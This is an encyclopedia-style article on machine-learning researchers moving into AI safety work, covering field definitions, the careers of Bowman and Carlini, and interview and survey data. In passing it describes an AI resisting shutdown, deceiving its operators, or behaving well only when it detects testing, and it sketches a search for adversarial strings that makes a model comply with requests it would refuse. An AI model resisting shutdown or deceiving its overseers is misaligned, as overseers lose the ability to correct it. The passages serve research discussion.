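# Mainstream machine-learning researchers and lab engineers moving into AI safety work

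## What counts as moving into safety work

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data instead of following a programmer's rules. AI safety research is meant to prevent harm from AI systems. Few people worked in both fields for most of the 2010s, but that changed after 2020. Academics who had studied image classifiers or translation systems began to present their papers as safety work, and engineers who had made AI products more capable joined safety teams at the companies that sell them. Safety's share of accepted papers at three leading machine-learning conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, according to *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026).

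A mainstream entrant is someone who trained and made a career in ordinary machine learning before taking up safety work. Entrants differ a good deal in what they change. One may leave a university for a company and run the same experiments there. Another may stay in the same office, with the same students, and start on a question that would have made no sense for the models of 2015. A count that includes both shows little about whether the research changed.

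### The fields the entrants came from

Capabilities research aims primarily to improve what AI systems can do, and it is the main business of the AI companies. Researchers design models, gather training data and run very large computations. A typical question is how far a language model's error rate falls when a company trains it on ten times as much text.

Robustness is how well a model keeps working when its inputs are unusual or when an attacker has chosen them. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to recognize stop signs even when they are tilted, half hidden or shown on an LED panel. In the most studied version of the problem, an attacker takes an image *x* and looks for a change *δ*, smaller than some fixed size *ε*, that makes the model put the wrong label on *x* + *δ*. A typical research question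 is what kind of training makes a classifier give the right label for every change smaller than *ε*.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model and why it gives its outputs. Older work on "explainable AI" might highlight the part of a photograph that most affected the model's label. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, contrast this with "mechanistic" interpretability (researchers dispute the word), which aims to give a causal account of the model's intermediate computations. A typical question is which internal parts of a language model retrieve the fact when it correctly names the capital of France.

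Natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language, is decades older than today's chatbots. For most of its history, researchers built a separate system for each task, such as translating a sentence or answering questions about a passage. They also put great effort into checking whether a system's good score meant what it seemed to mean. A typical question was whether a program that answered questions about a passage used the passage or guessed from the wording of the question.

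### The alignment community of the 2010s

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The people who first made it a research subject mostly came from outside the four fields above. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both analyzed advanced AI as a possible threat to human existence. Much of the early work was theory about idealized agents, with no such machines to experiment on. One argument was that a machine single-mindedly pursuing almost any goal would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it could not reach the goal once off.

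The community had some presence in universities and companies. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute was at Oxford, the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a center at Berkeley in 2016, and both DeepMind and OpenAI had safety teams. But most of what held the community together was outside these institutions. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded around 2000, was an independent nonprofit. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a community that sustained itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions as well as research papers. Many of its ideas and much of its money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.

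The field's meeting place was a website, the AI Alignment Forum. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, presented it as a hub for technical alignment research that would also make it easier for new people to start. However, the site's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) put the number of people who could post without review at 50 to 100, and stated that working on alignment professionally was not enough to qualify. According to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), the field had no conference of its own, only workshops and panels at the large machine-learning meetings.

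Most academics kept their distance from the AI safety community. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that they dismissed it as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how one feels about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Two recollections are thin evidence for what a whole profession thought, though they come from different sides, since Krueger had long worked on alignment and Saphra speaks as an academic observer of the community.

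### One object for both groups

In 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. It could translate, summarize and answer questions without separate training for each task, whereas NLP researchers had built many systems to do this work. Larger GPT-3 models could also do arithmetic, which, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, nobody had explicitly taught them. They also noted that larger models repeated popular misconceptions more often, and that models sometimes gave worse answers than they were able to give. The alignment community already worried about such problems, and anyone with access to the model could now test for them.

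ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, brought the two groups closer together. OpenAI had trained this mass-market chatbot partly with a safety technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had helped develop five years earlier. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. ChatGPT also refused some requests, which gave robustness researchers a new target for attacks.

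Safety researchers and NLP researchers may study the same language model for different reasons. Samuel Bowman (2022), a language researcher who wrote a guide to the safety community for newcomers from mainstream AI, thought that plain text-generating models were probably not the danger, but that systems derived from them might be. On that view, a language model is worth studying as a possible precursor to more dangerous systems. An NLP researcher might run the same experiment because millions of people already use the model.

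At ten conferences, older theoretical safety work continued at about the same rate while research on attacking and constraining language models grew. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from those conferences and found that the theory of idealized agents fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. But the total number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, so the number of these theory papers went from about six to about eight.

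### Four things that can change

When a person moves into safety work, any of four things may change.

- **Employer** is the organization a person works for and, inside a large company, the team.
- **Topic** is the question the research asks and the kind of system it asks about.
- **Method** is the procedure for answering it: the experiment, the proof, the measurement.
- **Stated purpose** is the reason the researcher gives for doing the work, usually in the abstract or introduction of a paper.

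Changes in a researcher's employer, methods, topic and stated purpose appear in different records. A staff page shows who employs a researcher but not which methods they use. A count of papers that mention alignment identifies researchers who state that purpose, but it may miss someone who changed topic years ago and never used the word.

Relabeling changes the stated purpose of research but not its topic or method. In the cases relevant here, it usually takes the form of an alignment framing, which presents the research as a contribution to alignment, whatever its method.

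Suppose a university researcher studies the robustness of image classifiers. The researcher writes a program that searches for small changes to photographs that fool a classifier, then trains the classifier on the altered photographs and measures how often it still fails. The researcher might then do any of the following.

The next paper uses the same photographs, search and training as the previous one, but its introduction has one new sentence saying that aligned AI systems will need to withstand attackers. This is relabeling, because only the stated purpose has changed.

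(b) The researcher applies the search to a language model. The program now looks for a string of characters that, when added to a request the model would normally refuse, makes it comply. The topic has changed, but the method is still largely to search for an input that makes the model fail, then count the failures. It needs some adapting because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by tiny amounts, and people may reasonably disagree about how much adapting makes a method new.

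(c) The researcher changes both topic and method, and asks whether a language model behaves well only when it has detected that it is being tested. The old search helps little here because a model that deceives its testers gives answers that look right, unlike a fooled classifier, which gives a visibly wrong label. The researcher has to compare the model's behavior in situations it takes for tests with its behavior in those it takes for real use, or look for evidence inside the model.

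The researcher has the same employer throughout. If they had joined an AI company's safety team and kept using the original photographs, a staffing record would show a move into safety even though their experiments gave no sign of one.

### Narrow and broad definitions of safety

Whether the invented researcher has entered the field also depends on where the field begins. Bowman called "AI Safety" the most common name for the community's project and, in the same sentence, "extremely vague". Two definitions do most of the work in studies of the field. The narrow definition covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and loss of control. The broad definition includes all of that and adds the general robustness, uncertainty, verification and explainability of any model, however limited. (Uncertainty research asks whether a model that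 claims to be 70% sure is right 70% of the time; verification tries to prove that a model meets a specification.)

Silva and Oduro use a narrow definition of safety, taken from AI companies' safety frameworks and the field's research agendas, although their paper argues that it leaves out harm to Black communities. The definition lets them exclude ordinary gains in reliability. They count attacks on large language models or AI agents as safety work, but classify attacks on narrow vision models as reliability work. An interpretability study counts as safety work, even if it uses a toy model, as long as it yields general insight into how models represent things or reason.

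Under these rules, paper (a) is outside safety and paper (b) is inside, although their methods barely differ. The new sentence in (a) doesn't change its classification, because the classification uses only titles and abstracts and excludes papers in which safety is a side note. The broad definition already included the researcher's original work on photographs, before the new sentence was added, so it would count this person as a safety researcher from the start and record no move into the field.

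The definition also affects how real papers are classified. Roytburg and Miller had earlier classified papers from overlapping conferences under a broad definition. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 papers that the earlier study had labeled as safety, and their own rules put only 27% of them in that category. Another 31% went to reliability because the two definitions differ. A further 32% went to general machine learning, partly because some of these papers used words like "safe" in a technical sense, as in "conservative" learning algorithms that avoid untested actions. The rest went to ethics. The choice of definition can therefore make it look as though many mainstream researchers have moved into safety, or hardly any.

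The case for a broad definition is partly historical. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) describe AI safety as a continuation of safety engineering in fields like aviation. They worry that a definition built around human extinction excludes people who do useful work but do not share that fear. They reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. Their search terms weaken this finding somewhat, because every paper from the database search had to contain a form of "safe", "robust" or "align", so robustness was bound to appear often. They also left out the web forums where the alignment community held many of its discussions. But they kept only papers whose stated motivation included a clear need for safe AI, so many robustness researchers were already giving safety as a reason for their work before the search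 closed in November 2023.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose a wider definition than either of these, under which a project belongs to AI safety exactly when it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This includes work on bias and privacy. It also makes relabeling harder to spot, because the only test is a project's aim, which outsiders learn mostly from what the researcher wrote. The roadmap by Hendrycks and colleagues can fairly be read in two ways, depending on whether the test is topic or stated purpose. Roytburg and Miller's broad definition follows the roadmap's agenda because the problems it lists include robustness of every kind. Harding and Kirk-Giannini instead cite the roadmap as an example of thinking centered on catastrophe, because it defines safety research with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks".

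### When old work bears on a new problem

Relabeling research as safety work can be accurate, even though the word sounds like an accusation. Results can turn out to matter for a problem that nobody had when the researcher obtained them, and a new sentence in the introduction saying so is then correct.

Robustness is a good example. Instead of writing down a goal for an AI system, engineers often train a second model to score the system's behavior, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. The first system then searches for behavior that scores well, and this search tends to find the scoring model's mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to an attack on a classifier, and the two are closely alike because each searches a trained network's possible inputs for a useful error. They conclude that scoring models need adversarial robustness, the same property the invented researcher had been studying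 in photographs.

It is less clear how much the photographs help. The classic attack may change an image only by less than *ε*, but a system in training has no such limit and can move far from anything people have rated. A defense that works against tiny changes might not help there, and the roadmap advises against relying too heavily on the small-change version of the problem. The new sentence in paper (a) is therefore best read as a prediction about scoring models, which the researcher could check by trying the defense on one.

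## What researchers who moved say about their reasons and their work

A few researchers who took up safety work, most of them prominent, have publicly explained why. Their accounts can show that some researchers moved for a given reason, but not how many did, and they tend to appear when the writer has a new lab or employer to present. They are still the most direct evidence of stated purpose, and anyone can compare them with what the same people did before and afterwards. Samuel Bowman, who came from NLP, and Nicholas Carlini, who came from robustness research, have written enough over the years to make the comparison worthwhile.

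### Bowman's benchmarks

Bowman finished his doctorate at Stanford in 2016 and went straight to a faculty post at New York University (NYU). He became known for benchmarks, which are shared tests that researchers use to compare their systems. Potts (2023), who co-supervised his doctorate, interviewed him about them in *Podcast episode*. Bowman's first benchmark, SNLI, tested whether a system could tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Existing collections held a few thousand examples at most, too few to train a neural network, so Bowman paid people online to write new sentences and collected about 500,000 pairs.

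Systems soon scored well on SNLI but didn't seem very impressive at language in general. Most of SNLI's sentences described everyday photographs, and Bowman worried that systems were memorizing facts about dogs, frisbees and beaches. He and his colleagues built a successor, MultiNLI, from ten kinds of text and gave systems training examples from only five. To his surprise, the systems did about as well on the other five.

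Something similar happened with GLUE, a set of nine language tasks. Some early papers left out one task as impossible, but better-trained versions of much the same systems could soon do it. Bowman had hoped for "a long gradual slope", but most of the progress came quickly.

### The argument about underclaiming

Bowman (2021) argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that NLP researchers, because they disliked hype, had begun to describe language systems as weaker than they were. He called this underclaiming and gave four case studies.

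The clearest example is that researchers cited old failures as if they applied to new systems. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that a simple program could alter a passage so that question-answering systems failed on it but people did not. The best system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on ordinary passages and 39 on altered ones. By 2019 a newer model scored 89 and 69, roughly halving the error on altered passages. Yet a prize-winning 2020 paper cited the 2017 result to support a claim about "current deep learning systems".

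Analysis that lagged behind new models had a milder version of the same effect. Bowman randomly sampled ten language-model analysis papers from a 2021 conference. None studied a model newer than summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, which Google had released in 2018. The choice of model could matter a great deal. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model of nearly identical design, got 96% right.

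Another case involved Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's philosophical argument that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. Bowman accepted this if "meaning" is the relation between language and the outside world. But the argument can't be used to predict how well such a system will translate a letter. He found papers that cited it as though Bender and Koller had measured performance.

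The remaining case concerned tests that people build by writing questions and keeping only those that a particular model gets wrong. That model is bound to do badly on the test, and so are similar models, whatever their general ability. Bowman pointed out that the same method could produce a test on which a careful person would score zero, since careful people sometimes disagree with the majority answer.

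Bowman gave two reasons why researchers can do harm by describing their own field too modestly. First, they can lose credibility. A company that runs a language system can see that the system works, so if researchers have said that such systems understand nothing, the company has less reason to believe them when they warn, correctly, that the system is biased. Second, nobody can prepare for much more capable systems while the experts deny that there has been progress.

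Bowman then introduced NLP readers to a literature they rarely discussed, which argues that highly capable AI might free the organizations that own it from outside control. A system might also learn an objective slightly different from the intended one, or gather power because power helps with almost any goal. People might not notice in time because they cannot read a neural network's reasoning. Bowman called none of these arguments conclusive, but as far as he knew, nobody had easily refuted them.

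He argued that their concerns deserved attention whether or not the worries were valid. If they were, NLP should shift effort from building larger models to interpretability, control and evaluation. If they were mistaken, influential and well-funded people had misunderstood language models, and correcting them would be valuable. The paper's practical advice was much more modest, and researchers could follow it without considering catastrophe. Anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it.

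Bowman described the paper's purpose somewhat differently to different readers. Its abstract is mostly about accuracy and credibility, though it mentions "more distant future advances". When he asked alignment researchers for comments on a draft, he said he wanted to introduce the NLP community to concerns about AI risk, because most of the researchers he had met at its conferences seemed not to know the arguments. The two purposes are compatible, and the paper has a section headed "Catastrophic Risks". But someone who classified it by title and abstract, as Silva and Oduro did with their conference papers, would see little of the second purpose.

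One reader of the draft doubted that the fight against hype was the explanation. The reader objected that academics in many fields understate what existing methods can do, often because a flaw in the old method is a good reason to publish a new one. Bowman largely agreed and admitted that his explanation was too charitable to some of the papers. The objection concerns motives and doesn't dispute his examples. His sample of ten papers is small, but when he repeated the exercise for another conference, the typical delay was still two years, compared with nearly three in the first sample.

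### From NLP to alignment research

Bowman had earlier argued for safety work indirectly, by discussing researchers' citation habits. In 2022 he founded the NYU Alignment Research Group with about a dozen researchers and began making the case to his NLP colleagues directly.

He argued that language models were improving faster than he or professional forecasters had expected, and partly by accident. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, though nobody had designed it to. Companies had good reason to keep building larger models, since earlier results suggested that the new abilities would cover the cost of training even if nobody could predict what they would be. After another decade or so at this rate, models might behave like humans in most language use, reasoning and planning.

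Bowman argued that such systems would make existing harms worse. A government, for example, could have the equivalent of one censor for every citizen. People would also give the systems long-range goals, and on this point Bowman drew on the alignment community's old argument about machines that resist shutdown. Such a machine would also have reason to deceive its operators.

He thought this danger was unusually hard to study because a model needs a fairly clear picture of its situation and its operators to deceive them, and he did not see one in the models of 2022. Suppose developers train a model to be truthful and the training appears to work. A model with little awareness of its situation has probably learned something like "tell the truth", but a more aware model might have learned to tell the developers whatever they already believe, which would produce the same answers wherever the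 developers were right.

Bowman saw two possible responses. The world could halt all research that might lead to powerful AI, but this would take unprecedented coordination and surveillance and give up much of the benefit. Or it could ensure that everyone who builds such systems does so responsibly, which would require effective alignment techniques that every builder uses, and governance of whoever controls the systems. He preferred to try the second, and thought that people with his training should start working on the techniques because many of the open problems "look like NLP research".

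The group's first projects were on new topics for Bowman, although the method was still to give language models carefully built tasks and measure what they did. The new topics partly answer a skeptic who might suspect that he had only found a better reason for carrying on, since the problem he thought most important happened to need his existing skills. A benchmark like SNLI works only if people know the right answers and can mark the system's work. Several of the NYU projects were about scalable oversight, where people may not know the answers. The group studied how someone can use an unreliable model to solve a problem that the person could not solve alone, and whether a model trained to be truthful on easy questions will be truthful on hard ones.

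In the 2023 interview, Potts raised the suspicion that "alignment" was a new name for existing work. Bowman had explained that developers first teach a model how language and the world work, then communicate what they want it to do, and that the second step is called alignment. By that definition, anyone who had trained BERT to compare two sentences had been doing alignment research. Potts called the term "a weird and confusing branding for something we all do".

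Bowman replied that the word is most useful for thinking about future systems. One can imagine a system that already knows how to do everything people want and still does not do it. This helps his case, but Potts was right that the definition covers a great deal of ordinary NLP. Bowman gave a better defense later in the conversation, when he said the group would look for questions that did not depend on weaknesses that would predictably disappear as models improved. That limits the topics the group can choose, and by 2023 it would have counted against building another GLUE.

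Bowman's employer changed last, and gradually. He was already on sabbatical at Anthropic when he founded the NYU group. He wrote on his NYU page from 2024 that he was on extended leave, mostly to lead an Anthropic group that worked on alignment and evaluation. He later wrote on a personal homepage that he led a research division there focused on technical AI safety. *Sam Bowman*, a profile from the safety research training program MATS, describes a group that studies alignment and the welfare of AI systems "with a particular focus on evaluation", which Bowman also worked on in the SNLI years.

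So Bowman's stated purpose was changing by 2021 and his topics by 2022, but he kept much of his method. Institutional records alone would make this history less clear, because they conflict on when he led the NYU group. *Samuel Bowman*, a biography from the nonprofit Foresight Institute, dates his leadership to 2022–24, but NYU (2026) still named him as one of the group's leaders in July 2026.

### Carlini's change of employer

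Nicholas Carlini studies adversarial machine learning, or how attackers can make a model fail or leak secret information. In March 2025, he announced in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) that he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years and would join Anthropic for one year. He had already co-written a paper explicitly about safety, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, in 2021.

Carlini left DeepMind because it had become much harder to get papers approved since he joined Google Brain, a research group that Google later merged into DeepMind. He believed that research on security flaws should be open by default and that scientists should write papers for other scientists, without polish from a press office or hedging from lawyers. He concluded that DeepMind's leadership shared neither belief. He wrote that he had kept publishing only by forcing papers through "regardless of what the rules say",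 though outsiders might think he had published without trouble. He did not blame his colleagues or immediate managers. The post is a much shortened version of a document for those colleagues, and it omits the particular disputes, so outsiders cannot judge them.

Carlini considered starting a security nonprofit, which had interested funders, and briefly considered a university post. His most important reason for choosing Anthropic was that working at a company that trains large models would let him influence their design before release. He also thought he was better at doing technical work than at advising others on theirs. His third reason was that the choice was easy to undo, since he could leave a company after two months without harming anyone else, while he would have to stay at a nonprofit for two or three years.

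Carlini knew that joining another AI company was an odd way to deal with a company's interference. He had spent more than twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic, from the founders to junior researchers, and came away fairly confident that they saw safety findings as something to publish rather than a competitive advantage. He also admitted that he had received assurances another recruit might not get, and advised readers never to trust a company completely.

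Fear of catastrophe is not among Carlini's reasons. He wrote that he did not expect full artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people in every area, in the next two or three years. But he was very uncertain, and he would reconsider his plans if AGI looked possible after a year.

Carlini explained the uncertainty eight days later in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025). He admitted that he had thought of language models as toys from about 2018 to 2021, even after GPT-3. Now he would not be surprised if models outperformed human experts at most intellectual work within three to five years, or if they only became cheaper and somewhat better. He still believed that some fundamental obstacle would turn up, but had "no earthly idea" what it would be.

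By November, Carlini's account of his work had changed more than his forecast had. In *Are large language models worth it?*, an expanded version of a talk to language-model researchers, Carlini (2025) reported that he now spent about half his time on risks he would once have called science fiction. He was measuring how well models can automate attacks on computer systems and looking for ways to stop people from tricking a model into helping with biological weapons. He made light of his field's standard demonstration, an altered photograph of a cat that a classifier labels guacamole. He said he did not regret his years on the subject, but that nobody really had to worry about that attack.

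Some of this shift probably came before Carlini changed employers, because he was comparing his new work with what he did "two or three years ago", well before he left Google. The shift was also limited, since he continued part of his older research and the new topics still required someone who thinks like an attacker. He wrote that he did not know how to do effective research on misalignment itself. He disagreed with most of the arguments for expecting human extinction, but urged others who disagreed to find scientific grounds for their view instead of dismissing the idea.

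The one-year term has passed. In 2026 the programmer Simon Willison noted that Carlini had appeared in an Anthropic video, where he described how one of the company's models could link several software flaws into a single attack. Carlini changed employers and his topic changed by about half, but his method and stated purpose stayed largely the same.

### Changes of team, regrets and returns

Alex Irpan moved from robotics to AI safety without leaving Google DeepMind. The post about the move, *Switching to AI Safety* (Irpan, 2024), begins with "boring personal reasons". After eight years, Irpan had been on the robotics team longer than the last three managers, wanted a change, and had thought about making one three years earlier. Irpan's feelings about AI safety itself were "complicated". Personal motives like these are probably common in any profession.

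Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of modern neural networks, writes in *AI Safety Research* that he began to change both the topic and the purpose of his work in early 2023. Before that, he had worked on making AI more capable and applying it for society's benefit. He then asked what could go wrong as AI approached or passed human intelligence, and began to work on systems that would be safe by design.

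In May 2023, the BBC ran a headline saying that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. He later wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he had never said this, although he had tried to tell interviewers about a psychological difficulty. His correction is a good reason to prefer researchers' own writing to press accounts.

Joseph Redmon, a graduate student who helped create the widely used object-recognition system YOLO, expressed plainer regret but did not move into safety work. He gave up computer vision research because of the effect it was having. *Code No Evil*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes his view that the technology had "almost no upside and enormous downside risk". Researchers who think this can try to make the technology safer or stop working on it, and a history of people who entered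 safety research leaves out those who stopped.

Some researchers planned from the start to move only temporarily. Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, announced a plan to spend a year on safety work for OpenAI, mostly from home, while keeping 30% of the time for a quantum research center and students. Aaronson then meant to return full-time to teaching and to quantum questions, "my main intellectual love in life".

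David Duvenaud is a professor at the University of Toronto who holds a research chair in generative models, systems that produce text, images or other data. From June 2023 to October 2024, while on sabbatical, he led a team of five at Anthropic that built evaluations the company needed to keep its own safety commitments. He has since returned to the university but changed subjects. According to MATS's *David Duvenaud*, he now works mainly on how to keep states and institutions serving human interests once AGI exists.

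This work is further from ordinary machine learning than anything Duvenaud did at the company. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper he co-wrote, argues that humanity could lose control of its future even if AI systems faithfully follow their operators' instructions, according to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organization 80,000 Hours. A staffing record would show Duvenaud entering safety work in 2023 and leaving it in 2024, but heSkept working on safety topics after that.

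### The reasons compared

Fear of catastrophe explains Bowman's change of topic, and probably Bengio's, but not Carlini's change of employer. Bowman published his worries in 2021, before his leave from NYU began, which partly answers the usual objection that people invent their reasons afterwards. His 2022 argument is weaker evidence because he was already at Anthropic by then and recommended the company to readers who wanted a job.

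Freedom to publish was a major reason Carlini left one company, but not why he took up safety, which he was already studying. More surprisingly, he expected to find this freedom at another AI company. The guarantees he received were personal, so his experience is a poor guide to what a less famous recruit could expect.

Access to large models mattered to Carlini and Bowman for different reasons. Carlini wanted to influence models before anyone could use them. Bowman complained that academics judged the technology by older models, or by ones small enough to run on a university's computers, and that ten minutes with a current model would have refuted some of their claims. A researcher who had moved to Anthropic from Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, said after a year that the advantage they had most underestimated was access to the company's data, especially records of how hundreds of employees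 used AI to write code. The same researcher reported relatively low output for the year and blamed a shortage of projects with good ideas behind them.

Scientific interest is also a reason, though a less prominent one. Bowman told Potts that research on language models felt like a "treasure hunt" for abilities that nobody knew about. Someone with no worries about safety could enjoy that too, so it is hard to know how much of the work it explains.

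Neither Bowman nor Carlini gives pay as a reason for moving. This is weak evidence that pay didn't matter, since few people would mention salary in a public farewell. Carlini did tell readers in November 2025 that he would gain financially if language models succeeded, and that they should read his opinions with this in mind. Bowman disclosed that part of his NYU group's funding came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, and encouraged colleagues interested in similar work to apply there. A grant like that can pay for research on a new topic, though it adds nothing to a professor's salary.

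Carlini called it a privilege to be able to leave a good job over an annoyance when many people in technology were struggling to find one. He could choose between a company, a nonprofit and a university. An engineer whose only offer is from a safety team may take it for the salary, and has little reason to write an essay about the decision.

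## Interviews and surveys of researchers who had not moved

Most machine-learning researchers stayed out of safety work and so had no move to explain publicly. Interviewers and pollsters have asked some of them about AI risk. Their answers show what they believed, but not whether they changed their employer, topic, method or stated purpose. Only one of these projects followed up to ask participants what they had done since.

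### The Gates interviews

Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers over Zoom in February and March 2022, about nine months before ChatGPT was released. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates picked 92 of the researchers at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. The other five came from outside recommendations. About two thirds of the researchers worked only in universities, and 38 were doctoral students.

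Gates paid the interviewees and did not mention AI safety in the invitation, so the subject should not have attracted or repelled many people. But Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors agreed to talk. Those who did were probably more sociable than average or more interested in the money.

After asking some open questions about the benefits and risks of AI, Gates presented two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended them to", and that this is dangerous. Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive told to maximize profit without exploiting anyone, an instruction that nobody knows how to turn into mathematics a machine can optimize. The second argument, an old one in the alignment community, was that such a system would resist shutdown.

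For each argument, 55 of the 97 said at some point that it was valid. These counts are generous because they include people who wavered, and at least 18 of the 55 who accepted the first argument also called it invalid in the same conversation. Skeptics thought that developers would solve such problems as part of their normal work, that tests would catch them before release, or that nobody would give a system such a badly designed goal. Some pointed out that people have alignment problems too.

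Most of the researchers (76%) had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of alignment. Still, 30 of the people who accepted the first argument had never heard of alignment.

### Interest in alignment research

Of the 55 people who told Gates whether they would work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested and three already did such work. Almost all of the 13 needed to learn more first, or wanted a specific research question or some incentive. Later that year, Bowman wrote an essay well suited to such people, telling NLP researchers that many open problems resembled their existing work. Most of those who were not interested had other priorities and skills, or felt too far from the forefront of the subject to be useful. Some wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems before considering alignment work.

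Interest in alignment work differed little between interviewees who accepted the alignment argument and those who did not. Fifty people gave an answer on both the argument and the work. Among those who called the argument valid, 24% were interested and another 8% were already doing alignment research. Among those who did not, 31% were interested, but that is only four people out of 13, and Gates tended not to ask skeptics about alignment work, to spare them frustration. The skeptics who were asked were probably more receptive than the rest, so agreement may matter more than these figures suggest. Gates also worded the question in several ways and asked it more often in later interviews.

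### The follow-up

At the end of July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees to ask about the interview's effects and for permission to share their transcripts, which the other 11 had already given. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to take a new action in their work.

During the interview, each of the 12 had either said they were not interested in alignment research or given no answer. Eleven of the 13 interested people replied to the email and none reported a new action, compared with seven of the 28 who had said no. Chance could explain this difference, since distributing the seven at random among these 39 people would put none in the interested group about 8% of the time. Even so, expressed interest clearly did not predict new actions well.

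Gates asked only for a yes or no, so we don't know what the actions were. A new research project would count, and a conversation with a colleague might too, even if the person had no intention of working on alignment.

Reports of a lasting effect on beliefs are just as hard to interpret, because respondents weren't asked which way their beliefs had changed. Of the people who had accepted the alignment argument, 45% reported such an effect, compared with about 60% of everyone else. Some skeptics may have become more worried, while others may have found the conversation interesting but remained skeptics, or found better reasons for their doubts.

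Both figures also come from what people told an interviewer who had paid them and talked with them for most of an hour. Gates had no comparison group of uninterviewed researchers, so nobody knows how many would have changed their minds over those months without an interview.

The interview answers have a different weakness, which is how they were sorted into categories. A colleague did most of the sorting, with help from Gates. Neither worked blind, so what else they knew about a speaker could have influenced their labels, and Gates did not check every label. The project's own report calls the process "somewhat haphazard". This matters most for questions such as whether someone accepted an argument, where a long, hesitant reply had to be labelled yes or no.

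### Differences between fields

NLP researchers were harder to convince of the alignment argument than interpretability researchers. Among interviewees who described their work as NLP, 57% never called the argument valid, compared with 25% of those who described theirs as interpretability or explainability. Computer vision was the most skeptical field, at 62%.

The groups were small, with eight people in interpretability and about 13 in NLP, so interpretability's 25% is two people. Gates also sorted interviewees by their websites and Google Scholar profiles, and considered these labels more accurate. Under them, NLP's figure hardly changed, at 58%. Interpretability was part of a larger group with robustness, privacy and fairness, and only 18% of that group failed to accept the argument. The contrast therefore remains fairly clear with either set of labels.

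The difference between NLP and interpretability researchers did not extend to the argument about shutdown, which 38% of each group did not accept. One possible reason is that interpretability researchers have often seen a model learn something other than what its designers intended, but have no similar experience of a model resisting its operators.

No NLP researcher in the sample expected AGI within 50 years. Yet under the second set of labels, NLP researchers were more interested in working on alignment than those in any other field. Only six of them answered that question, so the result is close to anecdotal, but it fits the weak link between accepting the argument and wanting to work on alignment.

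### The survey of NLP researchers

Within months, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, including Bowman, ran a larger survey of the same field, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), in May and June 2022. They asked whether respondents found it plausible that an AI system's decisions could lead, within this century, to a disaster on the scale of all-out nuclear war or worse. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed at least weakly.

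Of the 480 people who completed the survey, Michael and colleagues reported results only for the 327 who had co-written at least two papers at the field's main conferences in the previous three years. The 36% also excludes anyone in that group who called the question ill-posed or declined to judge it. The 327 were about 5% of the researchers who met the publication requirement. Americans were heavily overrepresented, and 37% of respondents had found the survey through Twitter.

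Someone can find an event "plausible" and still think it has a one-in-a-hundred chance, but nuclear war is a high bar for severity. Some respondents complained that they would have agreed if the statement had described a milder disaster, so the figure probably understates how many were seriously worried about harm from AI. Others objected to the idea that a machine makes "decisions" at all, since people choose its data and its uses.

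Women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%) agreed more often than the average respondent. Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups may doubt society's ability to manage dangerous technology because existing systems have harmed them disproportionately. If so, some researchers worried about catastrophe for reasons other than the alignment community's arguments.

In the same survey, 58% agreed that understanding AGI and its benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers. The organizers deliberately left AGI undefined, so respondents may have agreed with different claims.

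### Whether opinion moved

The best evidence of change comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has asked authors at leading AI conferences nearly identical questions since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) compares three rounds of the survey, the second conducted before ChatGPT's release and the third after it.

| Answers from AI researchers | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
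|---|---|---|---|
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
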